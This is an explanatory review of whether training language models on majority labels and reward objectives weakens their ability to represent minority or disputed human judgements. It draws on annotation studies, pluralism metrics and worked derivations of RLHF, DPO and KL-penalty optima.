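# Does optimising language models for majority-correct answers erode their ability to represent minority or disputed judgements?

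## Majority labels, reward training and what it means to represent disagreement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, largely by rewarding answers that match a reference answer or that human raters prefer. This is largely unobjectionable when a question has one correct answer, as in arithmetic. But people also ask the models disputed questions, such as whether a joke is offensive or a tax is fair, and researchers and companies use them to label posts, grade other models' answers and stand in for survey respondents. Training a model to give the one expected answer may make it worse at showing that a sizeable minority would answer differently.

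Suppose 100 people read a social media post, and 60 say it is hateful while 40 say it is not.

### How 60 against 40 becomes a single label

Suppose 100 annotators, the people who label a dataset, judge whether a post is hateful, and 60 say it is. The dataset can keep all their votes as a soft label (60% hateful, 40% not hateful), but more often it keeps only the majority label, the answer that most annotators gave. The post is then labelled "hateful", exactly as it would be if all 100 had judged it hateful.

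Majority labels are useful because annotators sometimes misread instructions or click the wrong button, and a vote among several of them filters out some of these mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project that trained models on people's comparisons of summaries, taking the most common label among three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

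Not every dissenting vote is a mistake, though. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors from human label variation, Plank's 2022 term for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences of view. How many of the 40 dissenting votes belong to each category is an empirical question, but a majority vote discards them all.

Real projects seldom have 100 votes per item. Xu and colleagues point out that the major public datasets of human preferences have either one annotator per item or several votes merged into one label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that, because of cost, most of the comparisons OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, were labelled by only one contractor, although the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. With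 so few votes, the final label depends partly on chance. If the wider population divides 60 to 40 over the post, a lone annotator will record "not hateful" four times in ten, and a majority of five annotators will do so about one time in three.

### What each stage of training rewards

Language models are first trained to predict text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If 60% of the comments on posts like ours in the training text call them hateful, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "hateful" a probability of 60%, not 100%. For this reason, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Position* that more text from a population ought to improve a model's representation of it. But the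 people who write on the internet are not our 100 annotators, so the model may learn how opinion divides among those writers instead. A model with only this training is a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to example answers written by contractors or other models, so it rewards the model for reproducing them. Sixty examples that call the post hateful and 40 that do not would teach the model that split, whereas a single example with the majority label teaches it to give that label with certainty.

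Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers to predict the raters' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of raters preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If 60% of raters prefer the answer "hateful", the difference is about 0.4; if 99% do, it is about 4.6. A reward model trained on enough votes therefore retains some information about how divided the raters were. The language model is then trained to generate answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human answers, classes this kind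 of objective as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours the most common answer over the full spread of answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, directly raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, with larger adjustments when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Under the same assumptions about preferences, DPO has the same objective as RLHF, which is high reward with limited drift.

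Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also replaces the raters with a program that checks the answer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, a correct answer received a fixed reward of 10 and any other answer received nothing, again minus a penalty for drift. If a developer applied this to our post with the majority label as the reference, "not hateful" would receive the same reward as gibberish. RLVR is also a common way to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

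That application is hypothetical, however. The Tulu 3 developers used RLVR on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as limits on format, and did not reward the models for siding with a majority on hate speech. If this kind of RLVR changes how a model handles our post, the change must have carried over from training on quite different material. That is a stronger claim than that a model trained on majority labels will produce them.

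Current developers apply these stages in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a reasoning model trained with text prediction, then SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs with DPO and then on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, this time with no penalty for drift. The developers also released models in which reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, so researchers can study that stage without SFT or preference training.

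### What representing the 40 could mean

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why text prediction alone makes a poor assistant. We might want a model to represent a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A model can be good at representing what people think and bad at answering as they would, or the reverse.

Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would not. A model succeeds at emulation if, when asked 100 times whether the post is hateful, it answers "yes" about 60 times and "no" about 40 times. Someone who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs this. A model succeeds at estimation if, when asked what share of people would call the post hateful, it consistently answers "about 60%", even if its own verdict on the post never varies.

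*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) shows that a model can describe a distribution more accurately than it reproduces it in the probabilities it assigns to answers. The researchers told a model the probability that a coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were badly off, even though the prompt gave the correct figure. The model came much closer when it stated the percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. The same pattern appeared with human opinions on political, cultural and literary questions. GPT-4's stated percentages differed from those of the human groups by an average of 0.229, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.278 for its sequences of 30 answers and 0.550 for the probabilities it assigned to a single answer. An even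 spread over all the options would have scored 0.363.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a similar gap in three open models from other developers. They asked the models to respond as typical members of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with a model's highest stated percentage was not the one it was most likely to give. The models' own answers were far too concentrated, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) between 0.17 and 0.51, against 0.77 for the human respondents. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87. Conclusions about the same model can therefore differ greatly depending on which of the two abilities a researcher tests.

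Steerability is the ability to answer from a specified perspective when the prompt asks for it. For our post, one might ask for the judgement and reasons of a reader who does not find it hateful, without asking for percentages. It is hard to tell whether the answer is faithful, because a model that changes its answer on request may only be producing a stereotype, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They propose comparing the answer both with the model's default and with independent evidence of what the people in question think. It also matters whether the prompt names a view, which has definite content, or a group, whose members will usually disagree about the post too. A model that gives all women under 30 the same opinion, for example, hides their disagreement even though it follows the instruction.

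A model can also represent disagreement by describing several views in a single answer, for example that some readers find a post hateful because of the group it mocks, while others take it as satire. The model doesn't need to vary its answers or give accurate percentages for how many people hold each view. This may be the most relevant form of representation for ordinary chatbot users.

Most later work uses Sorensen and colleagues' names for these aims. A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. It has steerable pluralism if its answers faithfully reflect the perspective that the prompt specifies. It has Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, if it presents all the reasonable answers, including any that a significant part of the population would agree with.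 An answer that forty per cent of people agree with surely qualifies. Read strictly, their definition of distributional pluralism describes emulation, so a model that only estimates the split correctly does not meet it, though researchers often score both against the same survey data.

Overton pluralism needs its own measure, which Wu and Bodhwani split into coverage, the share of the views people hold that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the views in the answer that people hold. If an answer about our post gives both sides and a third position that nobody holds, it has full coverage but a validity of two thirds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a coverage score and tested it with 1,208 participants. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that such a score always rises as an answer includes more views, although adding one group's view may lower another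 group's approval, and a longer answer is harder to read. Sorensen and colleagues also point to the risk of false balance, where an answer gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. They note that RLHF may encourage Overton pluralism to the extent that raters like balanced answers. RLHF could therefore make a model better at Overton pluralism even if it makes the model worse at emulation.

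### Measuring the distance from people's judgements

The most common measure for emulation and estimation is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. A model that always calls our post hateful has shares of 100% and 0%, while the human shares are 60% and 40%, so its distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. A model that calls the post hateful 90% of the time has a distance of 0.3.

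Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use two measures that recur in the research on annotators. One, which they call DistAlign, is the average absolute error of the predicted share, so lower scores are better despite the name. For a yes-or-no question it equals total variation distance, so the always-hateful model again scores 0.4 on our post.

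Their other measure, VarCorr, tests whether a model can pick out the items on which people disagree. If a share *p* of annotators says yes, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for our post and at most 0.25 for any item. VarCorr is the correlation, across many items, between this human variance and the variance that the model's predicted shares imply. A correlation can't be calculated from one post, so the table adds two more, which 90% and 20% of annotators call hateful, and compares four imaginary models.

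| Imaginary model | Predicted shares (human: 60%, 90%, 20%) | DistAlign (lower is better) | VarCorr (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.23 | undefined |
| Right tendency, too confident | 75%, 95%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Every split reversed | 40%, 10%, 80% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Always even | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.27 | undefined |

The reversed model is wrong about every post but has a perfect VarCorr, because a 40/60 split has the same variance as a 60/40 split. The majority-only model's VarCorr is undefined, because its predicted variance is always zero. Neither measure is enough alone, which is why Ni and colleagues report both.

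The even model shows a different weakness. Its error on our post alone is only 0.1, lower than any confident model could achieve, yet it used no information about the post. Liu and colleagues found a real case when they ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated percentages matched survey answers from each. Mongolian respondents' answers happened to be spread nearly evenly, and Mongolia came second even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

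Some studies report Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It averages the human and model distributions, measures how far each is from that average using the older Kullback-Leibler divergence, and takes the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. It is about 0.24 for the always-hateful model and our post. Unlike Kullback-Leibler divergence alone, it stays finite when a model gives no probability to an answer that some people choose.

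All of these are averages of a kind, and averages can hide the people of most interest here. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a question on which people split 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% is off by a total variation distance of only 0.1, yet it gives no probability to the answer that one in ten respondents chose. They also show how errors can cancel between groups. Suppose our annotators come in equal numbers from two communities, and 80% of one and 40% of the other call the post hateful. A model that swaps the two rates still gets a perfect score for predicting 60% overall, but it misjudges each community by 40 percentage points.

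### Two kinds of calibration

Developers often report that a model is well calibrated, which does not necessarily mean that it represents disagreement well. Confidence calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Disagreement calibration is the match between the model's distribution of answers and the distribution of human judgements. On divided questions, improving one can worsen the other.

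Ni and colleagues use the same split as our example to show this. If "correct" means "matches the majority label", a model that calls our post hateful with 100% confidence has zero calibration error. A model that always identifies the majority label with full confidence could have zero error over a whole dataset. Anyone who read its confidence as a forecast of human judgement would conclude that nobody disagrees with the majority.

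Conversely, a classifier that represents human disagreement perfectly can score badly on calibration. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) considers an ideal classifier that outputs the exact human shares. For our post, it would give "hateful" a probability of 60%. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and it scores as badly underconfident on the standard measure. In a test on about 1,500 sentence pairs, for each of which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, the ideal classifier had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, scored better, at 0.14.

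Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the model's average total variation distance from the human judgements fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual items closely matched the human split. Good confidence calibration is useful where answers are right or wrong, but it is not evidence that a model represents minority judgements.

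### The parts of the question

Whether optimising for majority-correct answers erodes a model's ability to represent minority judgements involves several questions. The most basic is whether anything is lost. Testing this requires comparing the finished chatbot with the same model before post-training, because a chatbot may score poorly when its base model did no better. If there is a loss, the next question is which ability it affects. A model may stop producing varied answers but still be able to estimate how people's judgements divide, or argue the minority's case when asked.

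Most chatbots have gone through SFT, preference training and often RLVR. Comparing the model before and after all of this training cannot show which stage reduced its ability to represent disagreement, or whether the cause was the method or the particular examples and raters.

Losing the ability to represent disagreement does not always matter. Sorensen and colleagues accept that varied answers are undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and few people would want a moderation system that removes the same post only six times out of ten. But Ouyang and colleagues, whose method did much to establish preference training, doubted that the average labeller's preference is always the right target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they thought it might be better to give more weight to labellers who belong to that group. A developer who has kept only the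 majority label cannot do this.

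## What repeated human annotation shows about minority labels

A model can lose a minority judgement only if the minority labels reflect real judgements rather than mistakes. If the 40 annotators who did not call our post hateful had misread it, a model would be better if it ignored them. Researchers can investigate whether minority labels are mistakes by asking many more people to label the same item, or by asking the same people again later.

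### A hundred judgements per item

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task that looks far less contentious than labelling hate speech. An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. From two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, they took only items on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed, roughly 15% of those available. ChaosNLI can therefore be used to study how people divide over disputed items, but not to estimate how common such items are.

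Projects usually check annotators by seeing whether they agree with one another, but that doesn't work when disagreement is what is being studied. Nie and colleagues instead tested annotators on items with a clear answer, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. Applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work had to get five of these right, and 40% failed. The researchers blocked another 14% for poor accuracy on further clear items, some of which were hidden among the real ones. The annotators who stayed got about 92% of the clear items right, which gives a rough idea of how much carelessness remained. If 8 in 100 annotators slip even on a clear item, slips alone could explain a minority of 7 in 100, but almost certainly not a minority of 40.

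One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, which became the official label, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Another premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Overall, the new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, so the majority label from five annotators on disputed items is often not the one most people would choose.

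Nie and colleagues also gave 200 items from each dataset to a second group of 100 people, none of whom had labelled for the first. The two groups' answers were split in very similar proportions. The average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the groups was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 between the first group and an even split over the three answers. But the two groups' majority labels differed on 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items. This can happen when people divide almost evenly, because a few votes can then change the majority label without changing the proportions much.

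### Two camps or one uncertain crowd

A recurring split does not prove that people hold two different views. If every annotator were undecided and picked an answer on a whim, two groups of 100 would also split in much the same way.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between raters was only noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and had 50 raters judge each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would form a single hump around the true answer, with a wider hump for a harder pair. So for each pair they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves, with the number of curves inferred from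 the data, and compared how well the two predicted ten ratings they had held back.

The ratings for most pairs had a single peak, but for 20% of pairs the mixture included a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the extra peaks were not sampling noise.

Raters did not agree more when they were given more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because they fill in missing context differently, by showing new items as single words, sentences and full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Some of that rise may be due to fatigue, since paragraphs take more effort to read. But the mixture's advantage over the single curve also roughly doubled between words and sentences, and fatigue should widen the existing hump rather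 than add a second one. The advantage did not change significantly between sentences and paragraphs.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, draws on results like these to argue that researchers should stop treating variation as noise. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right, whereas a sentence may support two readings. Plank accepts that a single label is fine for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", though not for one like "Is this comment toxic?". Plank also considered telling real variation apart from mistakes an unsolved problem.

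How much annotators agree depends on the question as well as the item. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used 300 TikTok posts on which annotators had answered five questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this gap, although a vaguer question can also lead to more mistakes.

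### Labels that annotators take back

The best evidence in favour of majority voting comes from annotators who changed their minds. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI to four annotators with a background in computational linguistics. The annotators could choose more than one label per item, but had to explain each in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

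The annotators did not stand by 11.4% of their own explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, 129 (14.7%) counted as errors, and these were concentrated among the rare labels. When the researchers ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, nearly three times the overall rate. Discarding rare labels is therefore a reasonable way to remove errors, but discarding these 100 would also remove 58 labels that were still supported by someone who had given them. Removing only the errors reduced the average number of labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5.

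Even a retraction can be hard to interpret. In one item, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. This annotator also retracted the label, so it counts as an error, although two of the other three thought the explanation made sense. By then all four had read each other's reasons, so some annotators may have retracted labels because they were persuaded or had doubts, not because they had noticed a mistake.

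Other studies that asked people twice had mixed results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of them again. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 between annotators' earlier and later labels, and about 0.32 between different annotators. We would expect this gap if people have standards of their own, but 0.44 is still low, and many labels changed.

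*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the view that disagreement is mostly real. Two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than either annotator's did with their own first scores. Much of the original disagreement had disappeared. However, the researchers had picked many of these texts because the first scores were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement whatever their cause.

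Few projects check whether annotators agree with themselves over time. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported such a check, though many of the rest will have collected no labels. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of preference data, which developers use in post-training. It found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

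### Separating beliefs from slips

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe these possibilities with a statistical framework adapted from survey research and psychological testing. In their model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things.

| Component | Meaning | Example for our post |
|---|---|---|
| μ (item) | The reading that people share | It mocks a group |
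| δ (annotator and item) | A stable difference in how this person reads this item | She thinks that mockery falls short of hate |
| β (item) | Ambiguity that affects everyone | It might be satire |
| ρ (annotator) | A lasting habit of this person | He often misses sarcasm |
| σ (annotator, item and occasion) | A momentary lapse | She was tired and clicked the wrong button |

Only δ is a difference in what annotators believe. The last three components affect how reliably they report their beliefs. If δ is zero for everyone and the slips are independent, adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate, and the dissenting votes carry no further information about the right answer. If δ is not zero, adding annotators gives a more precise estimate of the majority view, but the minority will still disagree. Repeated judgements from the same person are useful because a single label from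 each person cannot distinguish these cases.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr. On ambiguous items, annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus (nine times the odds) and less likely to later reject their own label (0.68 times the odds). Both figures warrant some caution because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth does, but their results seem less decisive. By their rule, individual truths should produce large differences between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, and these should far exceed the differences between items. The variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for how readily each person accepted explanations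 when judging, and a strict judge does not necessarily read the sentence differently. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may side with each other because they share a shortcut or had the same training. It is hard to conclude more from only four annotators.

### Who is outvoted

Majority voting affects some annotators more than others. Suppose a post targets a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators, and a project picks five annotators at random. About 59% of these panels would include no member of the group, and fewer than 1% would have a majority of members. Even if every member found the post hateful, their view would almost never decide the label unless others shared it. The same applies to any group with few annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowd workers.

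Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the targeted group are usually well suited to judge whether a statement is harmful, since such statements affect them most and they are likely to know the harm from experience. The researchers built a system to predict how those members would rate a comment. One part predicts which group the comment targets, and the other predicts how offensive a given annotator will find it, from 0 to 4, using the text, the annotator's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online. The researchers trained the system on a dataset in which five people had rated each comment.

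Information about the annotators reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group fell 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. Three facts about a person (race, use of social media, and whether they think toxic posts are a problem) were about as useful as the full set of demographic details. None of this information should have helped if dissent consisted mainly of random slips.

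Fleisig and colleagues do not report how often the targeted group was outvoted, so we cannot tell from their results how many labels would change if its members decided. The group's members did not all agree. The error for individual members was still 0.73, and the researchers warn against treating a group as having one opinion.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied which judgements a majority vote removes, using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 950 posts had split votes, and on 405 of these (42.6%) the workers were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive". All three considered the post bad but disagreed on how bad it was. The majority label hides this disagreement, which matters if a platform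 deletes hateful posts and leaves offensive ones up.

The dataset also allows a check for careless reading, because the workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had split between hateful and offensive on the same post. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap among pairs who disagreed was 0.59, about the same as among pairs who had given the same label (0.57). This makes it hard to attribute the disagreements to inattention. The workers may still have understood the definition of "hateful" differently, and the researchers accept that with three votes per post they cannot tell a different threshold from a mistake.

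A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the unanimous posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. That gap alone isn't evidence of lost minority views, since a 2–1 vote is an unreliable standard. It is more worrying that the classifier was still 71% confident on average when it missed the majority label on posts that had divided the workers between "hateful" and "offensive".

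### When losing a minority label is a real loss

These studies suggest that a minority judgement is worth preserving if it recurs in a fresh group of annotators, if something about the people or the item predicts it, and if those who made it stand by it on reflection. All three conditions are needed because each can mislead on its own. A split can recur because everyone is guessing, or because the same share of readers misread a badly worded sentence every time. Dissent can be predictable because some annotators are less experienced. Fleisig and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Waseem in which such annotators were more likely to label items as hate speech. And people may stand by a label out of stubbornness, or drop a reasonable one because the others disagreed.

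The evidence is most complete for NLI, because the VariErr items come from ChaosNLI and each item therefore has both 100 votes and a second look. For hate speech, Fleisig and colleagues show that dissent is partly predictable, and the highlighted words in HateXplain are evidence against careless reading, but neither study asked annotators to reconsider their labels. It is therefore still uncertain how many of the 40 votes on a post like ours annotators would keep if asked to reconsider.

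A minority judgement can pass all three parts of the test and still be false. A common misconception will recur in every sample, follow from people's background and persist when they look again. The test establishes that people really hold the judgement, so leaving it out is a loss in a model that is supposed to represent their views.

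## What the training objectives predict

Suppose the 40 votes against calling our post hateful pass that test. Whether a model still represents them depends partly on what its training rewards. For one post with two possible answers, we can work out exactly the best a model could do under each objective. Actual training may stop well short of that optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

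### Rewards for matching a label

Let *q* be the probability that the model answers "hateful". Each time it answers, we pick one of the 100 annotators at random and give a reward of 1 if the answer matches that annotator's label and 0 if it doesn't. The two agree on "hateful" with probability 0.6*q* and on "not hateful" with probability 0.4(1 − *q*), so the average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

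Suppose 60% of annotators label an item "hateful" and 40% do not, and a model receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches that of a randomly chosen annotator and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "hateful" with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This rises with *q*, so the best policy is to answer "hateful" every time, which earns 0.60. A model that reproduced the annotators' split would earn only 0.52. The training data contain every minority vote, but the model still does best by ignoring them. With a 51/49 split the gain would be smaller, but the best policy would be the same.

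Suppose we ask the model what share of annotators would call the post hateful. We count "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as 0, and penalise the squared difference between the stated share *s* and each annotator's label. The average penalty is 0.6(1 − *s*)² + 0.4*s*², which is lowest at *s* = 0.6. It is 0.24 there, compared with 0.25 for a stated share of 50% and 0.40 for 100%. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithmic penalty used in text prediction and SFT is also one. When the label is "not hateful", the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for that label approaches zero, whereas under the exact-match reward, ruling the label out forgoes at most 0.4 on average.

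The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of reward. The table gives the best policy in each of the four cases when the objective has no other terms.

| Labels used in training | Reward for matching the label | Penalty that favours the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 100% "hateful" | 100% "hateful" |
| Individual annotators' labels | 100% "hateful" | 60% "hateful", 40% "not hateful" |

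Training preserves the split between majority and minority labels only when it uses individual labels and a scoring rule. For the top row, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that if each prompt has a single reference answer, the exact-match reward and the logarithmic penalty have the same optimum. A developer who has kept only majority labels therefore can't recover the minority judgements by switching from RLVR to SFT.

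Real datasets, however, contain many posts that a model cannot fully tell apart. Suppose a thousand posts resemble ours and one annotator labels each. About 600 of the labels will be "hateful", and SFT will teach the model roughly the right split even though no post has more than one label. If each label is instead the majority vote of five annotators, about 68% will be "hateful", and with 101 annotators about 98%. Adding annotators to each vote makes the labels more uniform, and SFT trains the model to match them.

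### What the penalty for drift does

Preference training, and often RLVR, also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when that stage began. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives each answer *y* a probability π(*y*) and the reference model gives it π_ref(*y*), the divergence is

KL = Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

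The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the trained model often gives answers that were improbable under the reference. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a small β means a weak penalty.

One might expect the penalty to protect the minority answer. To see how far it does, let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rewards for "hateful" and "not hateful", and let *a* be the probability that the reference model gives to "hateful". Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

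*r*₁ − *r*₂ − β[log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*a*/(1 − *a*))] = 0

and therefore

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *a*/(1 − *a*) × e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β)

Training multiplies the odds of "hateful" by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. DPO has the same optimum.

If annotators prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this split scores the preferred answer higher by log 1.5, or about 0.405. Under KL-regularised training, the optimal policy's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other are then the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

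| Inverse temperature (1/β) | "Hateful" if the reference is even | "Hateful" if the reference is already 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% |

Only the top left cell matches the annotators' split. In the right-hand column, the reference model already matched it, and training on perfectly accurate votes made the match worse because the majority's lead enters the optimum twice, once through the reference model and once through the raters' votes.

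Common settings lie at the bottom of this table or beyond it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which is an inverse temperature of 10 to 100. In their example of an 80/20 preference with β at 0.1, the optimal model gives the minority's answer 0.0001% of the time. At an inverse temperature of 100, the odds against the minority answer on our post would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. No actual training run reaches such odds, but longer training would bring a model closer to them.

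Rewards for verified answers behave similarly. If the reward is 1 for matching the majority label and 0 otherwise, the gap is 1, and with β at 0.1 the odds of "hateful" rise by a factor of about 22,000. With individual labels, the average gap is only 0.2 and the factor is about 7, which raises the probability of "hateful" to 88% if the reference model starts at 50%. A strong enough KL penalty therefore softens the bottom-left case in the first table. But Tang and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in their mathematics experiments, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty.

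### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this problem, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. Better data on what raters want would not prevent it, because the problem comes from how training uses the rewards.

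Xiao and colleagues concentrate on the reference model, whereas Slocum and colleagues concentrate on β. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, multiplying its odds by a modest factor still leaves it with almost none, however many raters like it. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the reference model's relative probabilities for the two responses were very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

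Their solution is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spread. For each response, the model receives its reward minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that response, so rarer responses earn more. Averaged over all responses, this bonus is the entropy of the model's distribution. For our post, the model maximises

*q*(*r*₁ − log *q*) + (1 − *q*)(*r*₂ − log(1 − *q*))

The derivative is zero when log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *r*₁ − *r*₂. Since this gap is log 1.5, the odds are 1.5 and *q* is exactly 0.6. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is the only penalty of its kind that reproduces the reward model's preferences for every set of rewards. The entropy bonus must have a weight of exactly 1, so methods that add a small bonus to encourage exploration don't reproduce those preferences.

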